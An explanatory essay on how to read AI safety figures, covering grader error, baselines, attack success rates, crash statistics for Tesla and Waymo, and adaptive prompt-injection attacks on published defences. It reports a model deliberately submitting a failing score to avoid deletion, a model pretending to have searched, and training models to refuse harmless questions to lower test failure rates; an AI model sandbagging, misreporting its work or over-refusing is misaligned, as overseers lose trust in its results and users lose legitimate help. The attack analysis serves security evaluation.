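The choice of cases can greatly change the reported failure rate. On prompts that OpenAI had selected because earlier models handled them badly, GPT-5.4 broke the harassment policy 21% of the time, about 450 times the rate in the traffic estimate. A company that published only the traffic estimate would be giving a best-case figure.

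In the system card, OpenAI says it uses the traffic estimates mainly to check for worrying regressions, and they seem fairly good at that. Williams and colleagues looked at three successive releases and nine kinds of prohibited content, such as hate and sexual material. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The estimates predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those cases, while OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts did so in seven.

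The method is less reliable for exact rates. After release, Williams and colleagues found 634 harassing replies per million in real conversations. This was 36% above the rate implied by the card, even though OpenAI had expected the filters around the model to bring the real rate below its estimate. A revised forecast, which the researchers settled on before looking at the results, was further off, at 365 per million. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would match its predecessor's rate of 560 would have been closer than either forecast. Across the 20 kinds of misbehaviour the researchers tracked, the forecasts were more accurate than that assumption for 11, but no more accurate on average. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed substantially.

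A larger sample would not have fixed this. The researchers analysed about 700,000 conversations from the weeks after release. At 634 per million, they would contain about 440 harassing replies, with chance variation of only about 40 either way. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behave. Their worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. They forecast 17 cases per million and found 352.

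OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this comparison, including the test that the method failed, because few safety figures come with a later measurement of how accurate they were. The researchers also found that they had copied one of the old rates wrongly, in a way that favoured their method, and corrected the mistake.

### Rare dangers in a large denominator

Some failures can happen only in a small share of conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, show signs of suicidal thinking or intent. A model that responded dangerously to all 500 and handled everything else perfectly would still score 99.95%. Fixing the problem would raise the score by only 0.05 percentage points, which a reader would probably take for noise.

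If only one kind of message can produce a failure, the overall failure rate is that kind's share of all messages multiplied by the failure rate within it. The useful denominator is therefore the number of messages of that kind. Williams and colleagues found that 37 in every million GPT-5.4 replies gave unsafe help involving self-harm or suicide, a success rate of 99.9963%. If 500 messages per million still show suicidal intent, and all 37 failures were replies to those messages, the model failed on about 7% of them. This is a rough calculation, since the two figures come from different periods and use different definitions, and some of the failures may have followed other kinds of message.

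Counting by reply also hides failures in long conversations. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI used a second AI to play a user in distress over many turns, and reported the share of the model's replies that complied with policy. A conversation with one harmful reply out of 20 counts as 95% compliant. In its own self-harm tests, Anthropic asked whether the model had behaved appropriately throughout the conversation. If each reply independently has a 97% chance of being acceptable, only 54% of 20-reply conversations will contain no failure, so the same model could score 97% by OpenAI's method and 54% by Anthropic's.

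Some dangers are so rare that even a large simulation will probably miss them. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

A failure can appear in the data without anyone noticing it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit of the 700,000 real conversations would reliably catch a new type of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. On those assumptions, finding nothing rules out only types more common than about 29 per million. The rule of three would give about 4 per million, because it assumes that the checker recognises the first case. A type that occurs 29 times per million replies would occur 29,000 times in a billion. The researchers therefore recommend keeping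 other tests that aim directly at rare and severe failures.

### When the grader is wrong

Graders miss real failures and flag acceptable answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect on the measured rate:

measured rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (share of acceptable answers flagged × (1 − true rate))

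When real failures are rare, false alarms can make up most of the result. A grader that wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 2,500 would report 400 violations per million for a model that had none, not far below GPT-5.4's 466. If 400 of those 466 were false alarms, a new model with half as many real violations would appear to have improved by only 7%. At these rates, even a grader that is right 99.9% of the time could be too inaccurate. Williams and colleagues say that OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but they acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

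Chouldechova and colleagues show that a grader's errors may not cancel out when it scores two models. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader judges about 80% of each system's answers correctly. Yet on average it reports a success rate of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. That happens if, for instance, it flags 76% of the first system's real failures and 16% of its acceptable answers, but 90% and 30% for the second. The second system looks much less safe only because the grader's error rates differ between the two.

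A developer that can choose the grader for an attack test could sometimes choose which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that Andriushchenko and colleagues ran on two Claude models. A grader that followed fixed rules put the attack's success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made Haiku look safer. A ChatGPT-based grader reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

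If the developer publishes the grader's error rates for each model, readers can correct for them by solving the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − share of acceptable answers flagged) / (share of real failures caught − share of acceptable answers flagged)

For the second system in the example, that gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample that includes both answers the grader passed and answers it flagged. The correction works well for common failures. For rare ones, a tiny error in the false-alarm rate can make the result badly wrong, so it is usually better for people to check every flagged case and a large sample of the rest.

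### Attack success rates that measure different things

An attack success rate can mean the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed, or the share of attacked tasks on which the attacker succeeds. These rates can differ widely, but researchers often use the same name for both. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They say a comparison is meaningful only if the two rates estimate comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately. They compare the usual mistake to judging a new drug by how many patients survive two years and the old one by how many survive three.

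One of their examples is a study by Huang and colleagues that reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreaking method and 31% for an established one, both against Meta's Llama 2. For the new method, the researchers generated 392 answers to each harmful request and had a scoring model pick the one most likely to count as a success. For the old one, they generated a single answer. A request that has only a 1% chance of working each time will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but these two numbers can't show it. (How many attempts a tester should allow is a question about the conditions of the test.)

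Harmless test prompts can also inflate an attack success rate. Chu and colleagues tested models on 160 supposedly harmful prompts in 16 categories drawn from AI companies' usage policies. Even without a jailbreak, the graders scored 31% to 52% of the prompts as successful attacks, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. In the political activities category, Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts in that category. They considered seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

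Prompts like these make a helpful model look unsafe, and they can also produce a best-case figure. A developer could lower a model's failure rate on such a test by training it to refuse harmless questions about dating or politics, which would not make users any safer.

Chouldechova and colleagues don't think every exercise of this kind needs to produce a rate, because a single successful attack is enough to prove that a weakness exists. They also think a comparison can be unfair even when the procedures are identical. A fair test of abusive language in Canada, for instance, would need different materials in English and French but the same definition of abuse. Readers often can't tell whether two rates are comparable, because researchers define them ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. Recalculating a rate on a different basis is usually impossible unless the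 testers kept detailed records of individual attempts.

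## Checking what the figure is compared with

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in mental distress. It announced the update three weeks later in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reported a "65-80%" reduction in responses that don't meet the company's standards. The baseline, given in a footnote, was the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had released on August 15. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI compared the updated model with GPT-4o, the previous default, and reported smaller reductions.

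### One update measured three ways

The update covered psychosis and mania (which OpenAI labels "mental health"), self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance (attachment to the chatbot at the expense of real relationships). In each area, OpenAI estimated how often replies in production traffic did not fully comply with its guidelines before and after the change. It had psychiatrists and psychologists compare the new model's answers in difficult conversations with GPT-4o's. It also automatically tested the August and October versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per area.

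OpenAI published compliance rates for the automated test, so a reader has to convert them to reductions in failures before comparing them with the other results. On mental health, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of (73 − 8) / 73, or 89%. The same calculation gives 61% for self-harm, where failures fell from 23% to 9%, and 94% for emotional reliance, where they fell from 50% to 3%.

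| Fall in failures | Traffic, against August GPT-5 | Clinicians, against GPT-4o | Automated test, against August GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 65% | 39% (n=677) | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (n=630) | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (n=507) | 94% |

The headline range comes from the traffic column. OpenAI could truthfully have announced "up to 94%", and it deserves credit for using the estimate closest to what users experience. News outlets chose different figures from the same post. Windows Report's *OpenAI Reveals Data on ChatGPT Users Showing Signs of Mental Health Crises* reduced the range to "up to 80%", while DIGIT led with the clinicians' result, "just 39%".

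OpenAI gave no absolute failure rate for either the traffic estimate or the clinicians' ratings. A 65% cut could take the rate from 60% to 21%, or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* converts to about 560,000 people. If each of them had one relevant exchange a week, a 21% failure rate would mean about 118,000 poor replies a week, and a 0.7% rate would mean about 4,000.

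It's also unclear how OpenAI made the traffic comparison. It may have run the same conversations through both versions, or it may have compared replies from different weeks, in which case a change in who was using ChatGPT could have changed the rate. For self-harm, OpenAI credits the 65% to "additional safeguards and the improved model". It had also begun to reroute sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. A business that uses the model without those safeguards might see a smaller improvement. OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly.

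### A test made from one model's failures

The automated test produced the largest reductions for mental health and emotional reliance, probably partly because of how OpenAI built it. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied the announcement, the company built the tests around cases "in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". OpenAI gives its usual warning that such error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, but it doesn't mention that choosing cases this way can also distort the comparison between an old model and a new one.

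Suppose models A and B each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are independent. A tester gives model A 10,000 prompts and builds a test from the 1,000 it fails. Model A scores 0% on this test because the test contains only prompts it failed. Model B fails on 10% of them, so it scores 90%. The tester can then report that B has 90% fewer failures than A, although the two are equally good. If the tester had built the test from B's failures instead, A would have had 90% fewer failures than B.

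A third model, C, is actually twice as good, failing on only 5% of prompts, and scores 95% on the same test. The apparent reductions are 90% for B and 95% for C, when the true reductions are 0% and 50%, so the test barely distinguishes a model that has improved from one that hasn't.

In general, on a test made only of the old model's failures:

apparent reduction = 1 − (share of the old model's failures on which the new model also fails)

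Real models tend to fail on the same hard prompts, which makes the distortion smaller. If B failed on half of the prompts that A failed on, the apparent reduction would be 50%, and it would disappear only if B failed on all of them.

A real baseline model rarely scores zero on such a test, because a chatbot's answers vary and it will sometimes succeed on a prompt it failed before. OpenAI also refers to "existing models" in the plural, so the test may include failures by GPT-4o or other models. The more models contributed failures, the less the test is biased against the August version in particular.

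A later document shows another way the test may favour newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published that November, describes most of the test cases as lengthy chats in which older models have already given bad replies. The model under test has to continue the chat. An old model might well be more likely to give bad replies too if the earlier turns resemble its own writing.

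The November results are also evidence that the improvement was real. On the mental health test, the August model scored 25% and the October model 94%. GPT-5 Thinking, a related model that reasons before it answers, scored 47%, and its successor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, scored 68%. If the test were hard only for the August model, those two should have scored closer to 94%, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

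Training may account for some of the October model's higher score. OpenAI used the same detailed guides to teach the model and to score it. The score could have risen because the model became much better at responding to distressed people, or partly because it learned to meet the grading criteria.

A tester could remove the selection effect by running both models on fresh conversations drawn at random from the relevant traffic. Another fair method is to build the test from both models' failures, with an equal number of prompts from each. In the invented example, A and B would then each fail on about 1,100 of 2,000 cases. Outsiders can't make this correction. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that OpenAI gives "vanishingly little detail" about what these benchmarks test beyond the category names.

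### What the clinicians' ratings add

The clinicians' ratings give the smallest reduction in every area. They also compare the new model with GPT-4o rather than with August's GPT-5, so this column would matter most to someone still using GPT-4o and deciding whether to switch.

The October model failed 39% less often than GPT-4o and 65% less often than August's GPT-5, but the two figures can't be validly combined because the conversations and the judges were different. Combining them anyway would imply that the August model failed about 74% more often than GPT-4o (0.61 / 0.35), which raises a reasonable suspicion that the August version was an easy baseline. *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users* (Tangermann) reports that users complained when GPT-5 replaced the warmer GPT-4o, and that OpenAI responded by bringing GPT-4o back and making GPT-5 more sycophantic. If the August 15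 version included that change, part of the October gain may have come from fixing a recent mistake. The October and November score tables don't include the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had launched a week before August 15.

Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair. OpenAI doesn't report what share of responses the clinicians marked undesirable, and the level of agreement expected by chance depends on that share. Two raters who each marked half of all responses undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time, but if they each marked 20%, they would agree 68% of the time, and 71% would be hardly better than chance.

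Disagreement like this tends to make a real improvement look smaller. Suppose each clinician gives the correct verdict 85% of the time and their errors are independent. Two of them would then agree in about 75% of cases, which is within OpenAI's range. If the true failure rate fell from 40% to 10%, a 75% reduction, they would report a fall from 43% to 22%, a 49% reduction. So the clinicians' 39–52% may understate the update's effect, and the automated test may overstate it.

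The samples are also small enough for chance to affect the reported reductions substantially. The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, and OpenAI says that clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses, so n probably counts the answers from both models. If each model produced half of the 677 mental health responses and clinicians rejected 50% of GPT-4o's, the 95% range around the 39% reduction would run from about 26% to 50%. If they rejected 20% of GPT-4o's, it would run from about 13% to 57%.

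OpenAI describes the clinicians as independent, but they belong to a network it set up, and some members wrote ideal responses for the model to learn from. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same people wrote and rated responses, or whether the raters knew which model had produced an answer.

### What outsiders found

Several outside groups tested versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o in the same period. Their results don't settle how good the August baseline was.

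On August 28 and 29, 2025, Elaine Shen, Amandeep Jutla and colleagues gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 prompts with psychotic content and 79 matched ordinary prompts. OpenAI's baseline model was in use at the time. Clinicians who didn't know which version had answered rated the replies. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that, for the paid version of GPT-5, the odds of an inappropriate reply were about 9 times as high for a psychotic prompt as for an ordinary one (margin of error 4 to 21). For GPT-4o they were about 14 times as high (6 to 37), but the two ranges overlap heavily. Jutla told Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, that the team saw no difference between the two models.

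The "26 times" in that title compares psychotic prompts with ordinary ones on the free version, not the free version with the paid one. It is also an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in rates when bad answers are common. If the free version answered 5% of ordinary prompts badly, an odds ratio of 26 would mean that it answered about 58% of psychotic prompts badly, which is about 12 times the rate.

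The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o 120 prompts each on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. Futurism reported that GPT-5 gave harmful content in 63 of its answers and GPT-4o in 52. With 120 answers from each model, this difference of nine percentage points could be due to chance. OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect improvements it had made in early October. That is a fair reply for the updated model, but the August version of GPT-5 may still have been no safer than GPT-4o.

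The closest thing to an outside test of the update itself is *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Princeton and elsewhere. They had an AI model play a suggestible user in 20-turn conversations about conspiracies, mania and home-made theories. They tested the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI offers to developers and describes as matching the one in ChatGPT, then compared their early October results with those another researcher had obtained in mid-August using the same 14 opening prompts. In August, bad behaviours such as flattery and reinforcing delusions outweighed good ones such as pushing back by about ten to one. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o hardly changed over the same period.

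This supports OpenAI's claim of a large improvement between August and October, although Kirgis and colleagues present it mainly as a warning that a model can change without notice under the same name. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and the grader for this comparison was itself a version of GPT-5.

They also compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app, with two research assistants grading every reply. Bad behaviour, weighted by severity, was 69% lower with GPT-5. Sycophancy fell by only 53%, and GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance per turn. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation, while GPT-5 did so more as it went on, when the user was more likely to need help.

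A developer that compares its new model with an unusually sycophantic older one, such as GPT-4o, will report a larger improvement than it would against the model before that. *DelusionEval* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, includes results for GPT-4o, the older GPT-4 Turbo and the more recent GPT-5.4. On positive affirmation, where a lower score is better, GPT-5.4 scored 61.7, which is 30% below GPT-4o's 88.6 but only 4% below GPT-4 Turbo's 64.3. On telling users that they or their ideas have grand significance, GPT-5.4's score is 85% lower than GPT-4o's and 72% lower than GPT-4 Turbo's.

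### A baseline that changes between reports

In November 2025, OpenAI published new scores for the August and October models in the document that introduced GPT-5.1. Several results had changed, even though the models and test names were the same.

| Share of replies that passed | August and October models, as reported in October | The same models, as reported in November |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% → 92.6% | 25.1% → 94.4% |
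| Emotional reliance | 50.7% → 97.6% | 68.8% → 98.6% |
| Self-harm (intent) | 87.4% → 93.3% | 89.3% → 89.3% |
| Extremism | 93.3% → 92.5% | 92.2% → 97.8% |

The improvement on mental health remained. For emotional reliance, the relative reduction stayed at about 95%, but the gain shrank from 47 percentage points to 30 because the August model did better the second time. The October table showed a 47% fall in failures on suicidal intent, but that improvement disappeared. The extremism result went from slightly worse than the August model's to much better. OpenAI had warned in October that the tests might evolve, but it doesn't explain the individual changes.

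Even in October, OpenAI's published figures for self-harm differed. In the announcement, OpenAI reported that compliance rose from 77% to 91%, which is a 61% reduction in failures. The addendum of the same date has two self-harm tests, with rises from 87.4% to 93.3% and from 80.5% to 89.0%, which are reductions in failures of 47% and 44%. OpenAI may have used a different set of conversations or a stricter definition in the announcement.

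A few measures got worse with the October update, and OpenAI listed them in the addendum but not in the announcement. Besides doing worse on extremism, the model dropped by half a point or less on two tests with images, which is small enough to be noise. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions, its accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and its rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. The rise in made-up answers is probably too large to be noise, and it matters to users who want facts as well as sympathy.

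In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, the choice of baseline reverses the conclusion of a self-harm test with a simulated user. The new GPT-5.6 Sol model broke policy in 9.9% of its replies, which is three times the 3.3% rate of the June version it replaced but a third lower than the 14.8% rate of the May version. OpenAI compared the new model with the June version and reported a statistically significant regression. This was the right comparison because the June version was the model people had been using. OpenAI added that it had seen no such increase in experiments with real users and would investigate the discrepancy.

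OpenAI built the simulated-user tests, too, around cases that existing models handled badly. It cautions that readers generally shouldn't compare scores across system cards, because policies, graders and test sets keep changing. The oldest model in the August 2026 tables is GPT-5.3 Instant, so readers can't use the published scores to tell whether ChatGPT handles suicidal users better than it did in August 2025.

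### "Prove it"

Two weeks before OpenAI published the October figures, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would soon relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions, including those on erotica for adults. Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI and left in 2024, responded in a New York Times essay. Tangermann quotes him as writing that people deserve "more than just a company's word" and that the company should "prove it".

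Adler called the October release a great first step, but he complained that OpenAI had reported how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking without giving the rates for earlier months. The 65–80% figure measures how the model's replies changed, so it doesn't show whether fewer people were in distress, which is what he was asking. The share of users in distress could stay the same after the replies improved if most of them had been unwell before they opened ChatGPT. It could also fall, which would suggest that the old replies had been making people worse.

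He proposed that OpenAI publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a syndicated version of the essay, notes that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already do this for other kinds of safety data. A fixed schedule would limit a company's freedom to choose its baseline. If OpenAI had published failure rates every quarter, readers could have seen whether August 2025 was typical or unusually bad.

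### Human drivers as the baseline

Developers often compare an AI system with people instead of with an older model. Carmakers have done this the longest, and the disputes over their figures show what has to be the same on both sides of such a comparison.

Tesla began publishing quarterly crash rates for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in 2018. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles driven with Autopilot, one for every 1.29 million miles in Teslas driven without it, and one for every 670,000 miles for all US drivers. By those figures, a car on Autopilot goes more than ten times as far between crashes as the average car.

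But Tesla counts a crash if an airbag or another active restraint deploys, while the national figure covers crashes reported to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, pointed out in 2024 that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. It also found that Tesla doesn't learn of every Autopilot crash, because some cars fail to transmit the data. If only 18% of the national crashes count, the average driver goes about 3.7 million miles between them, and Autopilot's advantage shrinks from more than ten times to about two. That correction probably goes too far, because Tesla also counts some crashes in which a seat-belt tensioner fires and the airbag doesn't. It would also imply that Teslas without Autopilot crash nearly three times as often as the average car, which is hard to believe.

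Road type and drivers also affect the comparison. People use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Tesla owners differ from the average driver in age and income, and their cars are newer. Noah Goodall's *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data* tries to adjust for some of these differences by comparing Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas that had only active safety features, such as automatic braking. The crash rate on Autopilot was about 43% lower at first, but only about 10% lower after he adjusted for road type. He estimated separately that adjusting for drivers' ages would raise the reported crash rates by 11%. Tesla didn't release the underlying data, so he had to borrow the adjustments from other studies. His result is therefore better evidence that the published comparison exaggerated Autopilot's benefit than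 of how large the real benefit is.

In November 2025 Tesla published a more detailed comparison for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its more advanced system. The comparison separates highways from other roads and major collisions from minor ones, which addresses part of the criticism. Tesla reported about 5 million miles between major collisions, against about 700,000 for the average US driver. But a person still supervises the car and takes over when the software has trouble, so the figure reflects the person and the software together, in a newer car than most. It doesn't show how the software would perform alone.

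Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so the company can't credit its software with preventing crashes that a human driver prevented. Its researchers also match the baseline more closely, comparing the cars with human drivers in the same cities and on the same kinds of road, counting the same kinds of crash, and giving more weight to the areas where the cars drive most. With this method, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used liability claims instead of crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles it counted two bodily injury claims, where human drivers would have produced about 26. The reduction was 92% against all drivers and 90% against drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of it.

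Critics note that Waymo staff wrote or co-wrote this research. They also question the baseline, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That baseline suits a city estimating how robotaxis would change its injury count, because such drivers are on its roads. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a ride with a sober, careful friend needs a stricter comparison. NHTSA estimates that people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo's researchers raise the human crash rate to allow for that. An 80% reduction calculated with this adjustment would be about 71% without it. The adjustment is reasonable, and the difference is small compared with the effect Waymo claims.

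There is less evidence on deaths because they are rare. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no more deadly than human drivers. This is the rule of three again, applied to a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025.

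Outsiders can check more of Waymo's comparison than of Tesla's. Waymo lets people download the crash data behind its figures, while Tesla has had NHTSA redact the descriptions of crashes involving its robotaxis in Texas as confidential business information.

Waymo's choice of baseline came up again in January 2026, when one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting the child, and that according to its model a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. Waymo's comparison has the human approaching at the same speed as the robotaxi, but a careful person might have been driving more slowly past a school at drop-off time.

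## Checking the conditions of the test

In 2025, researchers tested two published defences against prompt injection with a standard set of replayed attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time. When the researchers let attackers adapt to the same defences, the success rate rose above 95% for both.

Several conditions can decide a test's result, including how hard the attackers try. A reader also needs to know how many attempts they had, whether the safeguards were on, whether the developer tested the version it sells, and whether the model detected signs that it was being tested.

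### Attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried to break 12 defences, including these two, in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. They had usually tested the defences on a fixed list of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack software that took no account of the defence. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, knows the defence and adjusts to it.

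For each defence, the researchers kept to the original test procedure where they could and chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Their automated attackers used the system's response to each attempt to revise the next one. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. They also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences.

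| How the defence works | Defences | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | over 95% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Screens text with a separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
| Screens text with a separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
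| Relies on something the attacker doesn't know | Data Sentinel | succeeded in every case |
| Relies on something the attacker doesn't know | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on a public benchmark's fixed attacks, but the adaptive attack reached 96% on the same benchmark. A fixed list is a weak test because its attacks worked on earlier models, and a developer can train a model to resist them without making it resist new ones. The MELON result shows why security researchers assume that attackers will learn how a defence works. A developer that tested MELON only against uninformed attackers would have reported a rate 19 points lower.

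Even the success rate for adaptive attacks depends on the attacker. In 29 scenarios that both the software and the contestants attempted, the software succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 queries for each. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, although the contestants weren't told which defences they might face. Three contestants tried all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the software. The comparison isn't quite fair, since hundreds of people could attempt a scenario and the software had a single run. But a developer could report either 69% or 100% for the same systems.

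Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence, so they allowed plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how expensive an attack would be for a criminal. Much of the work used only 80 test cases from one benchmark. The procedures differed between defences, so readers can't use the table to tell which is best. The researchers also tested the defences separately, whereas a company would probably combine several and suspend suspicious accounts. They report that combining filters didn't stop their attacks, but they still think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. The models they used date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better.

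Nasr and colleagues include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the defences they broke, Model Armor, is a Google product. The paper is therefore hard to dismiss as an attack on the industry by outsiders. Developers also have less excuse for publishing figures based on fixed lists of attacks, since their own staff have explained what is wrong with such figures.

A strong test can show that a defence fails, but not that it will always hold. The most a developer can truthfully report is that capable people who knew the defence tried hard to break it and failed. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know who the testers were, what they knew and how long they spent.

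### One attempt or a hundred

Most individual attempts in the contest failed. With MELON in place, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. A low success rate can still be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

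1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1% and the attacker tries 100 times, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Attempts | Success rate of 1% per attempt | Success rate of 0.1% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. It overestimates the risk when some targets are much harder than others. If attacks always succeed on one of 100 tasks and never on the other 99, the success rate per attempt is 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on every task still breaks only one. The formula also overestimates the risk when the developer suspends the attacker's account or fixes the weakness partway through.

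On the other hand, the formula underestimates the risk when attackers learn from their failures or share what they find. Once one person has published an attack that works, the next person's first attempt may be almost certain to succeed.

Mythos 5's results on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark provide a check on the formula. Attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 4.8% of the time within 100. From the one-attempt rate, the formula predicts 9.5% for 100 attempts, about twice the measured rate. Rounding could explain most of the gap, since a one-attempt rate as low as 0.05% would round to 0.1%, and the formula would then give 4.9%. If the true rate was closer to 0.1%, the gap probably arose because some of the benchmark's tasks were much harder to attack than others.

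The one-attempt figure makes the risk look 48 times smaller than the 100-attempt figure does. The relevant figure depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Someone who hides instructions in a single web page might get one chance with each visitor's AI assistant, but someone who emails 10,000 employees gets 10,000 chances. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, about ten would succeed on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

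Extending the curve beyond the published points is risky. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a 4.8% success rate within 100 attempts implies 39% within 1,000. The true figure would be lower if the tasks that survived the first 100 attempts are the hard ones, and higher if the attacker improves with practice. A developer can avoid the need to extrapolate by publishing the rate at several points, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts.

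### Tests of dangerous abilities

A developer that tests a model's coding ability wants a high score, so it has reason to use good tools and clear instructions. When it tests whether the model can help someone make a weapon, a low score is the reassuring result. Poor tools, unclear instructions or too little time can also produce a low score, and a developer that sees the result it hoped for has less reason to look for such mistakes.

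Limiting the number of attempts also makes a model look less capable. A model that solves a hacking challenge in 5% of attempts will probably fail if given one attempt, but has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. A weak setup can greatly understate what a model can do. In the earlier reruns of Meta's hacking tests, a better setup raised one score from 5% to 100%.

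A biology exercise with Mythos 5.2 shows how hard it can be to interpret a low score. According to passages of the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, teams used the model to plan projects in two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. However, the teams also reported "significant operational issues" with the product and its tools, not necessarily caused by the model, and they might have scored higher if the tools had worked.

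Other results from the exercise suggest that the model helped a lot. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished the task in 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that the reports would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Opus 5.5. Anthropic also found that the model made pervasive errors of judgement, such as overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the next biology threshold, but doubts that this kind of exercise would give warning of the first model that crosses it.

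A model can also underperform on purpose. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from a policy institute, describes a test in which a model worked out all the correct answers but submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Nobody had told it to preserve itself. Better tools would not have raised that score, so to tell whether a model tried, testers need other evidence, such as its reasoning or internal activity.

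### With and without safeguards

A model may fail to help with a dangerous request because it lacks the ability or because its safeguards stop it. The two cases look the same from outside, but if the safeguards fail, only the model that has the ability could help.

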